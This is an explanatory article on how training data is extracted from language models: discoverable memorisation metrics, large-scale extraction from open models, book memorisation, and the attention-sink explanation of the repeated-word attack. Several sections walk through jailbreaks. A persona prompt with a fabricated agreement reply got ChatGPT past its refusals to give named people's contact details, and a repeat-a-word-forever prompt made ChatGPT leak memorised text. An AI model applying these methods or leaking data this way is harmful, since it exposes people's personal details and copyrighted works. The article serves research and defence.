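The usual test for discoverable memorisation gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it produces the next 50. The test uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Most products instead use sampling, which chooses at random among the likelier tokens, so their answers vary.

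Greedy decoding can miss memorised text. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show this with an example from Pythia 12B, an open model built for research. The greedy output matched the original for 36 tokens. The correct next token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose another, and the output never returned to the original. With sampling, the model reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

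Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability of the passage. For a training text $z$ with a beginning of $a$ tokens and a continuation of $k$ tokens, the chance that one attempt produces the exact continuation is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Small differences in the probability of each token matter a great deal here. If the correct token has an average probability of 0.99, a 50-token passage has a chance of $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. If the average is 0.9, the chance is about 0.5%, more than a hundred times lower. (The average has to be a geometric mean, because the probabilities multiply.)

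The number of attempts then follows from the same formula as for Best-of-N. To see the passage at least once with probability $p$, an attacker needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

A 90% chance of success takes 3 attempts in the first case and 446 in the second. A passage that meets the condition for a given $n$ and $p$ is called $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable. Hayes and colleagues don't recommend particular values, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. One success in 446 attempts may be harmless for a stock phrase but serious for a credit card number, which a thief can check by other means.

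Instead of making the 446 attempts, a tester who has the passage can run it through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. Hayes and colleagues compared this shortcut with 1,000 real attempts at each of 250 passages, and the results agreed.

They then tested 10,000 e-mails from the energy company Enron, which are in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the model with 2.8 billion parameters, but sampling could extract up to 9.04% with enough attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the risk to ordinary users, who make few attempts. If a tester requires a 99.9% chance of seeing a passage, sampling from the smaller model takes about 170 attempts to match the greedy rate.

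With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same calculation on e-mails from a spam collection that the model had not been trained on. Even with 500,000 attempts, only 0.3% of these had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron e-mails. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) later adopted the measure in a framework for privacy audits, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied it to models that fill in tokens over several steps.

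### From 600 passages to millions

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted training data from GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They prompted the model with short strings from the web, then searched Google by hand for the text it produced. They confirmed about 600 memorised passages, which Nasr and colleagues estimated to be roughly 0.00001% of the training data.

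Larger models in the study memorised more, and much of the memorised text appeared only after a particular prompt. Carlini and colleagues also found that a model can memorise passages word for word without overfitting, that is, even when it predicts new text about as well as its training data.

Meanwhile, tests that gave models the true beginnings of training texts found that many could complete about 1% of their training data. Attackers' prompts had seemed to extract far less. Nasr and colleagues found that this was mostly because nobody could check the outputs fast enough to notice when the prompts worked, rather than because they worked far worse.

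"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" repeated the GPT-2 attack on nine open models with published training data. Each model generated one billion tokens from prompts that were random five-token snippets of Wikipedia. A program then compared the output with the training set and counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched exactly.

The 50-token minimum for a match comes from a search for overlaps between the largest training sets and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so the minimum was set at twice that length to be safe. A second check excluded low-entropy text, such as repeated spaces or a list of numbers, which is so predictable that a long match is unremarkable.

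The researchers used a suffix array to search the training data quickly. The array lists every position in the dataset, sorted by the text that runs from there to the end (the suffix). Because the list is sorted, a program can find a passage by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

| Model | Parameters | Share of output memorised | Distinct 50-token passages |
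|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 billion | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| RedPajama | 3 billion | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama | 7 billion | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

The other two models were versions of Pythia trained on data with duplicates removed, and their results fell within the same range. The share of output that is memorised can mislead, since a model that repeated one memorised licence thousands of times would score highly while revealing almost none of its training data. Counting distinct passages avoids this problem, although passages that overlap by all but one token still count separately. Even so, the attack was clearly far more effective than the 600 confirmed passages suggested.

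The attack still missed most of what the models had memorised. For GPT-Neo 6B, Nasr and colleagues compared their results with a list of sequences from an earlier study, which had prompted the model with the true beginning of each sequence. The attack extracted 1,799 of the 5,010 discoverable sequences, a share they report as 35%, despite generating several hundred billion tokens. It also extracted 618 sequences that the earlier test had missed, possibly because that test used greedy decoding. The list wasn't a typical sample of training text, since about 30% of its sequences were discoverable, so the 35% may not hold for the whole training set.

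### When the training data is secret

Anyone could download the parameters of models such as Meta's LLaMA, but not their training data. Nasr and colleagues therefore built a substitute by combining four public datasets, the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma, into nine terabytes of text. The suffix array for this text took up 45 terabytes, so they split it into 32 parts and loaded one at a time. Building it and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine.

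A match in this reference corpus shows that the text existed outside the model. The model couldn't have copied 50 tokens from a five-token prompt, and a match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The model therefore very likely learned the wording in training, from that document or another copy.

A passage with no match in the corpus may still be memorised, because the corpus lacks some of the training data. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs from ChatGPT and found 150 online, but the corpus contained only 70. Rates based on the corpus are therefore minimums, and comparisons between companies' models are uncertain. Mistral 7B's rate was 0.515% and Falcon 7B's was 0.069%, but part of the difference could come from how closely the corpus resembled each model's training data.

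### Estimating the total

The number of distinct memorised passages found keeps growing as a model generates more text, so a sample of one billion tokens doesn't show the total. Nasr and colleagues compare the problem to counting fish in a lake. An ecologist catches and marks $N$ fish, returns them, and later catches $K$ fish, of which $L$ have marks. The estimated number of fish in the lake is $NK/L$. This method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model produces some memorised passages far more often than others. The common passages keep reappearing, so the estimate is too low.

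Good–Turing estimation, which they used instead, doesn't need that assumption. In its simplest form, it estimates the chance that the next observation will be new from the number of things seen exactly once:

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of observations so far and $f_1$ is the number of distinct items that have appeared exactly once. If a tester has observed 1,000 memorised passages and 300 of them appeared only once, the next one has about a 30% chance of being new. Nasr and colleagues applied a smoothed version of this estimate repeatedly, simulating one observation after another, to predict how many distinct passages a much longer run would yield.

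For the nine open models, the predictions ranged from 2.1 million to 11.3 million passages. The researchers checked only one prediction against a much longer run, and it was far too low. From one billion tokens, the method predicted about 3.6 million passages for GPT-Neo 6B, but the researchers found more than 30 million in 500 times as much output. A short run contains little information about passages that the model produces extremely rarely, and there may be a great many of those, so the estimates are best treated as lower bounds.

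Early results can rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1.4B at first produced more distinct passages of training text than GPT-Neo 6B, but its output of new passages fell faster and GPT-Neo eventually overtook it. GPT-Neo 6B produced nearly a gigabyte of training text in total. The model compresses to a few gigabytes, and Nasr and colleagues estimate that memorised text takes up about 10% of its capacity.

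### What makes a model memorise more

Repetition is one cause of memorisation. Hayes and colleagues found that extraction rates for phone numbers that occur several times in Pythia's training data rose with the number of copies. Training on each copy can raise the probability of the same tokens further.

The two versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data memorised about as much as the originals, even though removing duplicates should reduce memorisation. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the estimated number of memorised passages fell only from 4.4 million to 4.1 million, and the memorised share of its output rose. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to the coarse method of deduplication. Removing only duplicate documents can leave a licence or a famous speech repeated in thousands of different ones.

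Larger models also memorise more. On the Enron e-mails, the greedy rate was 0.76% for Pythia 1B, 1.3% for Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% for Pythia 12B. These models were trained on the same data, so differences in training data don't explain the increase.

Longer training has a similar effect to repetition, because high-quality text is limited and training for longer means reusing it. Nasr and colleagues tested models trained with different numbers of passes over parts of the same web dataset, and found that more passes led to more extraction. Companies have a commercial reason to train for longer, because a small model trained for a long time can match a larger one and costs less to run.

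Longer prompts also uncover more memorised text, although the amount stored in the model stays the same. Llama 3.1 70B could complete passages covering about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50-token beginnings, and nearly 80% when given 800-token beginnings. A report of low memorisation may therefore partly reflect short prompts.

### Whole books in open-weight models

The *Beloved* figures come from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. Books3 is a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated as a torrent and that several developers used for training. The researchers sampled half of the 200 books at random and chose the other half themselves, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

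Earlier studies mostly reported averages over random passages. Cooper and colleagues instead moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average token probability of about 87%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one passage above a chosen threshold. The table shows coverage at higher thresholds for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the plaintiffs.

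| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

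Most models had memorised almost nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It could complete only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, so an average rate is a poor guide to how much of a particular book a model has memorised. Popular books are probably memorised more because fans and reviewers quote them across the web, but the developer's training choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% at the 0.1% threshold, while similarly large models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had 3.9% and 5.8%.

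High coverage doesn't mean that an outsider could extract the whole book. The test takes its prompts from the book, so someone would need about half the text to recover the other half. Some passages might also take a thousand attempts, with no way to tell which one was correct. However, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a whole Harry Potter book from just the first few words, with each new stretch continuing from the model's own earlier output. Their program supplied the chapter headings when the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. They present this as an extreme case.

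The controls make these results unusually convincing. The researchers ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training. In one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability below $10^{-13}$%, a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books. In a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could complete only widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A long match can therefore prove that a model memorised certain words without proving that its developer used a particular book.

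Most differences between the generated Harry Potter and the original were in formatting, such as spaces and capitals. An exact-match test rejects a passage for a single such difference. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much memorised text this test misses by allowing up to five single-token insertions, deletions or replacements in a 50-token passage.

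This is difficult because there are so many possible variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are over a trillion ways to replace just two of the 50 tokens. The researchers used beam search, which keeps a small set of the most probable partial continuations at each step, and then added up the probabilities of the completed continuations that were close enough to the original. This gives a lower bound on the true probability and takes about as much computation as 20 attempts, while reliable sampling can take about 100,000 attempts. They applied this method to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model.

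| Share of passages extracted | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most inclusive test found over four times as many memorised passages as the usual one. Its rate stayed near zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training, so the extra matches were not just coincidences. For long outputs from production models, researchers use a different measure, near-verbatim recall.

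### When a model claims to be quoting

A chatbot may say that a paragraph it produced comes word for word from its training data, but that claim is also generated text. The model may have learned that a famous line comes from *Hamlet* because many documents mention its source, but it has no list of its training documents to check an obscure paragraph against.

A model's claim that a quotation is authentic would be useful evidence only if it accompanied real quotations more often than invented ones. There is little reason to expect this when a user has asked for a verbatim passage, because the request makes such a claim likely whether or not the passage is real. None of the tests above relies on these claims, since the tester needs the original text anyway, and the model's claim adds nothing once the original is available.

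A statistical signal can help to choose which outputs to check. Nasr and colleagues compared how probable a text was under the model with how well an ordinary program could compress it. Text that is highly probable but hard to compress is a good candidate for memorised text, because general patterns of language don't explain its probability. They still confirmed the candidates by searching for them.

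Claims about new extraction methods need the same kind of evidence. *Exploiting Latent Space Discontinuities for Building Universal LLM Jailbreaks* (Paim, Mansilha and colleagues, 2025) argues that sparse training data leaves unstable regions in a model's internal representations, which attackers can exploit both to jailbreak the model and to extract training data. The researchers tested jailbreaks on seven language models, but they ran their extraction experiment on an image generator and didn't compare any language model's output with training text.

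Paim and colleagues submitted 12 generated portraits to two reverse image search tools. For 11 portraits, at least one tool found a matching person, and for eight, both tools named the same person. The researchers suggest that the model had memorised images from its training data. But face search measures resemblance, and a new portrait can resemble a real person without copying any photograph. The generated faces were also much alike, mostly young East Asian women in the style of social media portraits, so the matches aren't independent evidence. The study had no control group of portraits from ordinary prompts, which might have matched just as often. The researchers acknowledge the small sample and their lack of access to the training data, and describe the extraction of confidential or copyrighted data as hypothetical at this stage.

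Researchers could test the claim properly on a language model with public training data, such as Pythia. They could generate the same amount of text with and without the attack, count the distinct 50-token sequences in each that match the training data, and repeat the search against documents written after the model was trained. If the attack extracts training data, it should increase matches with the training data and leave matches with the later documents near zero.

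## How was ChatGPT first made to emit its training data?

ChatGPT is trained to answer messages rather than continue them, and to refuse requests for private information. In 2023, researchers tried two ways around this. They used a persona jailbreak to ask for the contact details of named people, and got plenty of answers, but many were only guesses. They also asked ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly. It eventually began to write something else, and this method produced thousands of passages from its training data.

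### Asking for named people's contact details

In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a person's name and asked for that person's e-mail address or phone number. They didn't know what was in the training data, so they chose details that were probably there. Some came from the Enron e-mails, which several websites host. The rest came from university web pages where computer science professors publish their office contact details.

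ChatGPT nearly always refused when asked directly. The researchers then put a persona prompt much like DAN before the question. A third, multi-step version added a made-up reply in which ChatGPT agreed to play the character, and invited ChatGPT to guess if it didn't know the answer or had ethical doubts. The made-up reply works like the Context Compliance Attack. The invitation to guess may help because a guess looks less like a disclosure.

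The researchers collected five answers for each name. The first three columns of results show how often the first usable answer was correct, and the last column shows the effect of choosing the most common of the five.

| Details requested | Plain question | Persona | Multi-step version | Multi-step version, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 addresses at enron.com | 0% | 29.5% | 42.0% | 59.1% |
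| 100 addresses at other domains, from the Enron e-mails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 professors' addresses | 0% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 300 phone numbers from the Enron e-mails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 professors' phone numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 59.1% is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because most of the enron.com addresses consist of a first name, a dot and a surname. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has learned this pattern can work out an address it has never stored. The addresses at other domains are a useful comparison, because one company's pattern doesn't help there. The multi-step version overcame nearly all of ChatGPT's refusals, getting it to offer an address for 97 of those 100 people, but every address was wrong.

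A better test of memorisation would have used Enron employees whose addresses break the company's pattern. The study has one stronger example, in which ChatGPT reproduced a long Enron e-mail word for word. This suggests that the collection of Enron e-mails was in its training data, though it doesn't show which of the addresses ChatGPT had memorised.

Li and colleagues think ChatGPT is more likely to recover the details of well-known people. That is plausible, because repetition increases memorisation and well-known people's details appear on more pages. But they didn't test fame directly. They labelled the enron.com addresses "frequent" and the others "infrequent", so they compared one company's addresses with everyone else's. ChatGPT's first answer was correct for two of the 50 professors, and at least one of its five answers was correct for seven.

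ChatGPT got at least six digits in a row right for some phone numbers. This is weak evidence too, because numbers from the same area or university often begin with the same digits.

The new Bing, which combined an OpenAI model with Microsoft's search engine, did far better with a plain question. It gave the correct email address for 47 of the 50 professors and the correct phone number for 24. Li and colleagues suspect that it mostly read these details from web pages it had just found. Only details recalled from the model's parameters would count as extracted training data. In one case, a professor had written "[at]" in an email address to hide it from automated collectors, and Bing converted it back on request.

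### Why ChatGPT seemed to have memorised almost nothing

Nasr and colleagues looked for passages of at least 50 tokens, which a model can't work out from a simple pattern. They had extracted such passages from base models by having the models continue short snippets of web text. This doesn't work well on a chatbot, because the chat template closes the user's turn before the model writes, so the model tends to reply to the snippet instead of continuing it.

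ChatGPT may decline when a user asks it to continue a text. The researchers gave it the opening of a passage about the BBC, cut off just before the number of staff, and asked it to write the words and continue. ChatGPT apologised and said the information was incomplete. The researchers later found that it had memorised the passage.

To measure this on a larger scale, they asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to programmers, to write out five random tokens and continue. They collected 50 million tokens of output and searched for matches in their reference corpus. They found that 0.02% of the tokens belonged to a matching passage, compared with 0.031% for OPT 1.3B, a small open-weight model, and 0.852% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that wasn't trained for conversation. By this test, ChatGPT seemed to leak less training data than any other model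 in the study, which might have suggested that its safety training had solved the problem.

### One word, repeated

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It usually repeated the word a few hundred times and then began to write unrelated text, which they called divergence. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the study, ChatGPT diverged almost every time, but only a fraction of the outputs contained training data, and much of the rest was nonsense.

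Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on queries and extracted over 10,000 distinct memorised passages. Roughly 3% of ChatGPT's output was training data, 150 times the rate with the random tokens. Several hundred passages were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000.

The output included all of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", paragraphs from novels, the abstract of a paper in Nature, and a lot of JavaScript that had probably got into the training data by accident. It also included a Bitcoin address and web links containing long random strings. These are especially good evidence of memorisation, because general knowledge doesn't help a model produce a particular random string.

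Some outputs joined two memorised texts, such as the GPL and MIT software licences. Nearly every sentence in such an output can be genuine even though the whole document never existed. Someone who finds a few of the sentences online could wrongly conclude that they have recovered a complete document.

The count of 10,000 is probably too low, because the reference corpus contained fewer than half of the sampled outputs that the researchers found online by hand. ChatGPT also produced more than 93% of the memorised passages only once, so further queries would mostly have found new ones. Good–Turing estimation gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, but the researchers put little trust in this number because they had so little data. If ChatGPT's output followed the same curve as that of a different model, GPT-Neo 6B, the total would be in the hundreds of millions, or about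 a gigabyte of text, but this is a guess.

### Memorised text that the usual test misses

Nasr and colleagues then checked whether the standard test for discoverable memorisation would have found the passages they knew ChatGPT had produced. They took the 1,000 longest, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and let it write 50 more. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly and another 4% with small differences, so it failed to complete over 90% of the passages, even though it had already recited them in response to a different prompt.

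The non-conversational model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75% of the same passages exactly. Since OpenAI probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, the researchers conclude that the passages came from the models' shared pre-training. They also conclude that later training left the memorised text in place and mainly made ChatGPT less likely to recite it when prompted normally.

ChatGPT's discoverable memorisation was therefore far too low to be an upper limit on extraction, and a developer who tested only the finished chatbot would have had little reason to worry. The test would have worked better on the base model, but OpenAI had not released it.

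Unlike most jailbreaks, the attack also uses a prompt that breaks no rule. It asks for a repeated word, with no persona, pretext or forbidden request. The attack may still exploit mismatched generalisation, since a conversation made up of one word repeated several hundred times is very unlike those used to train ChatGPT to behave as an assistant.

### Personal data in the output

The researchers checked 15,000 generations for personal data. They used search patterns to find phone numbers, e-mail addresses and postal addresses, and a language model to find less regular items such as names with birthdays, social media handles and disguised e-mail addresses. They then looked up each item in the reference corpus. Of the generations they tested, 16.9% contained memorised personal data.

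Among the generations that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% contained items that were in the corpus. By contrast, the jailbreak for Enron contacts at other domains produced 97 wrong addresses, because ChatGPT had to supply them on demand whether or not it had memorised them. After divergence, it was often reproducing a page that happened to include somebody's details, so the details were often right. However, an attacker cannot choose whose details will appear.

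The 16.9% figure applies to outputs of the attack, not ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers also defined personal data broadly, to include web addresses. They report recovering the details of dozens of people, but 16.9% of 15,000 generations is about 2,500, so many of the matches were perhaps impersonal. Looking up short items is also less reliable than matching 50 tokens, because a name or a birthday can appear in nine terabytes of text by coincidence.

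Some of the matches contained personal information. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* describes one output that included the e-mail signature of a company's founder, with a mobile phone number. The signature may already be on a public web page, but the founder might not expect a chatbot to send it to a stranger who asked for something else.

### Disclosure and OpenAI's response

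Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023 and told OpenAI on 30 August. They waited 90 days before publishing, a common period in computer security, and published at the end of November. Other people had noticed the strange behaviour in early August and posted about it, without realising that some of the text was training data. (The researchers hadn't realised it at first either.)

In the paper, the researchers thank OpenAI for working with them to mitigate the flaw. When 404 Media tried the attack after publication, ChatGPT refused the request. The outlet wrote that OpenAI had "patched it out" but got no immediate comment from the company, so its article doesn't establish what OpenAI changed.

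Refusing to repeat a word blocks this route to the memorised text but leaves the text in the model's parameters. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nasr's team later got production models to recite training data by fine-tuning them instead.

Nasr and colleagues described their attack as specific to gpt-3.5-turbo because it hadn't worked on any other production model they tested. Later results suggest that divergence is common and that ChatGPT was unusual in how much training data it emitted. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reports a similar test of its own models, using 3,750 prompts divided equally among 125 characters. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite about 69%. When a model didn't diverge, it had often refused or misunderstood the request.

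After divergence, only about 0.2% of the text that the Gemini models emitted counted as memorised, and much of that was standard code or web content. ChatGPT's rate was roughly 3%. The two studies searched different data, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is large. A developer who measured only how often a model diverged would have greatly overestimated how much training data it leaked. Google's figures are from 2025 and may not hold for its newer models.

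### Attention sinks

The 2023 study didn't establish why a repeated word makes a model diverge. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside four open-weight models (LLaMA 1, LLaMA 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B). Their explanation depends on attention, the part of a language model that lets each token use information from earlier ones.

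Each layer of the model updates the numbers that represent each token. In an attention step, token $i$ receives a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

Here $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ supplies and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives it. Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute different averages in parallel.

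A head's weights always add up to one, even when nothing in the earlier text is useful. Models often put the spare weight on the first token, which supplies little information and so barely affects the result. Researchers call a token that collects this spare weight an attention sink. According to earlier work cited by Yona and colleagues, sinks help models produce fluent text.

For this to work, the model has to distinguish the first token from the others. Yona and colleagues found that LLaMA 2 does so indirectly. In its first attention layer, each token tends to give weight to other tokens. The first token has to put all its weight on itself, because no token comes before it and a token can't use information from later ones. Its output is therefore its own value vector, $v_1$. The outputs for first tokens are different enough from the others that the researchers found a single neuron that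 perfectly separated the two groups.

In a slightly later layer, one or two neurons, which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, respond to this mark by adding very large values to the first token's representation. Those values attract attention in all the following layers and make the token a sink. When Yona and colleagues switched the neurons off, the values became much smaller, which is good evidence that the neurons cause the effect.

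### Why a long repetition looks like a single token

The first layer of LLaMA 2 marks a token as the first in the sequence when that token receives information only from itself. A long run of identical tokens produces nearly the same result, because the average of many copies of a vector is that vector.

Suppose that a prompt contains $k$ ordinary tokens, such as an instruction, followed by $n$ copies of one token whose information is $v$. Let $A$ be the total weight that the last copy gives to the ordinary tokens. The remaining weight, $1-A$, all goes to copies of $v$, so the output is

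$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j v_j + (1 - A)\,v$$

A lone token would have produced $v$. If no vector is longer than $r$, the difference is at most

$$\lVert z - v \rVert \le 2rA \le \frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

The constant $\delta$ depends on how much more weight the model can give one token than another. Because this is limited, each ordinary token's weight must eventually shrink as the number of copies grows. If every token had the same weight, a 20-token instruction would get half the total weight after 20 copies, but only 1% after 1,980.

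The position encodings in these models affect only the weights $\alpha$, not the information $v$. When all the copies are the same, moving weight from one copy to another doesn't change the average, so the model can't use that average to detect that it has moved on to the thousandth copy.

Yona and colleagues extend this result to a model with any fixed number of layers. They prove that, as $n$ grows, the final representation of the last copy approaches that of the same token with nothing before it. The model predicts the next token from this representation, so in the limit it predicts as if the instruction and all the earlier copies were missing.

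The theorem doesn't determine how many copies a real model needs. In LLaMA 2, the first attention layer's output came close to its output for a lone token within 500 copies. Creating a sink took 450 repetitions in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 1, about 1,000 in LLaMA 2 and Mistral, and 4,000 in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

As the word repeats, the first attention layer increasingly treats each new copy as the first token. The sink neurons add large values to the copies, and later layers give the copies far more attention than they should. The instruction has less and less influence, and the model stops following it. ChatGPT would have caused this itself, because each word it wrote became part of the text it used to predict the next.

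Nasr and colleagues had similarly suspected that a long repetition might have the same effect as the special marker that separates documents in pre-training. Developers often pack several documents into one sequence with this marker between them, and the model learns to disregard everything before it. OpenAI prevents users from typing the marker. In LLaMA 7B, the researchers found that some internal values of repeated tokens came to resemble those of the marker that begins a sequence.

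The account also fits the 2023 study's finding that only single-token words made ChatGPT diverge. The chance that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would repeat a single-token word again fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions, but for words of two or three tokens it stayed above 99% after several thousand. The theorem covers only repetitions of an identical token. A longer word makes the model alternate between different tokens, so their average needn't match any single token.

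The repetition doesn't have to be exact, however. Yona and colleagues found that different attention heads in LLaMA 2 help to recognise the first token for different groups of words, and that two different tokens from the same group can create a sink. They didn't measure how often such inputs make the model emit training data, but the finding suggests that a filter for repeated words wouldn't fix the underlying weakness.

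All four models had sink neurons, but the first attention layer behaved this way only in LLaMA 2. Even there, some words never became sinks however often they appeared. This variation may be related to the large differences between words in the attack on ChatGPT, where the most effective words yielded over 100 times as much training data as the least effective.

### The patch and its cost

Because so few neurons create the sinks, Yona and colleagues could prevent false ones with a small change to the model. Their patch takes a sink neuron's activity at the second token, where it should be normal, and copies that value to all later positions. This keeps the first token as a sink and stops repeated tokens from becoming sinks.

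To see whether the patch damaged the models, the researchers compared scores on five standard tests before and after. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Test | LLaMA 1 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
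| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for LLaMA 2, but Mistral's score fell slightly on every test, so a developer would want to repeat the tests before putting the patch into a product.

The patch's benefit is harder to judge than its side effects, because the researchers gave examples but didn't report how often the model diverged before and after. They also acknowledge that the patch doesn't fully remove the weakness. It stops the sink neurons from reacting to repeated tokens, but a model can still fail to follow an instruction when thousands of identical tokens come after it.

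### Why some of the text is memorised

Attention sinks help explain why a model abandons its instruction, but not why some of what it writes next is training data. Yona and colleagues list this as an open question. They say their models leaked training data, but their main example is weak evidence. Pythia 12B diverged into a short explanation of 3D printing, which they matched to a web page in the model's training data. The output only paraphrases the page, so it wouldn't pass the 50-token test, and many other pages explain 3D printing in similar terms.

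Reverting to base-model behavior does not seem to fully explain why ChatGPT leaked training data when it diverged. It emitted training data about three times as often as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the closest available comparison, although this explanation predicts similar rates. LLaMA 7B leaked less than the explanation predicts. It reproduces training data when given snippets of web text, but Nasr and colleagues got none from it when it diverged after a repeated word.

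Ko and colleagues found a partial answer in Llama 2 70B. They gave it 500 prompts that asked it to repeat a token, and it diverged in 78% of cases. At each step, they measured the entropy of the model's prediction:

$$H_t = -\sum_u p_{t,u} \log p_{t,u}$$

where $p_{t,u}$ is the probability that token $u$ comes next. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. With logarithms to base 2, a choice among eight equally likely tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

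Before the model recited memorised text, its entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens. In one case, this happened just before it began Psalm 23, "The Lord is my shepherd". Entropy sometimes also rose when the model produced nonsense or kept repeating the word, but usually by less and for a shorter time. Ko and colleagues conclude that sustained uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the model to emit memorised text in this way. They also found that deliberately raising a model's uncertainty extracted more training data than earlier methods. This is evidence that uncertainty helps cause the model to emit memorised text, although the inputs they used may have had other effects.

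Word-for-word recitation requires the model to assign a high probability to each token, so it seems odd that uncertainty should lead to it. One possible explanation is that a model with no useful context generates its first words almost at random. If those words happen to open a memorised passage, they make the next ones highly probable, and the recitation continues. Otherwise, the model produces ordinary text or nonsense. This would explain why uncertainty isn't enough by itself, but Ko and colleagues' measurements don't show that it is what happens.

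Outsiders can't check any of these explanations on the model that Nasr and colleagues attacked. OpenAI has not published the parameters of gpt-3.5-turbo, so nobody else can look for its sink neurons, and at the time of the study its API didn't return the token probabilities needed to calculate entropy.

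## Can a production model be made to recite a whole book?

The longest passage of training data that Nasr and colleagues got from ChatGPT in 2023 was a little over 4,000 characters, a few pages of a paperback at most, and they couldn't choose which text they got. A publisher has more reason to worry about someone who can name a book and get all of it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Claude recited four books almost completely, two of them still in copyright in the United States. Most of the other attempts recovered little.

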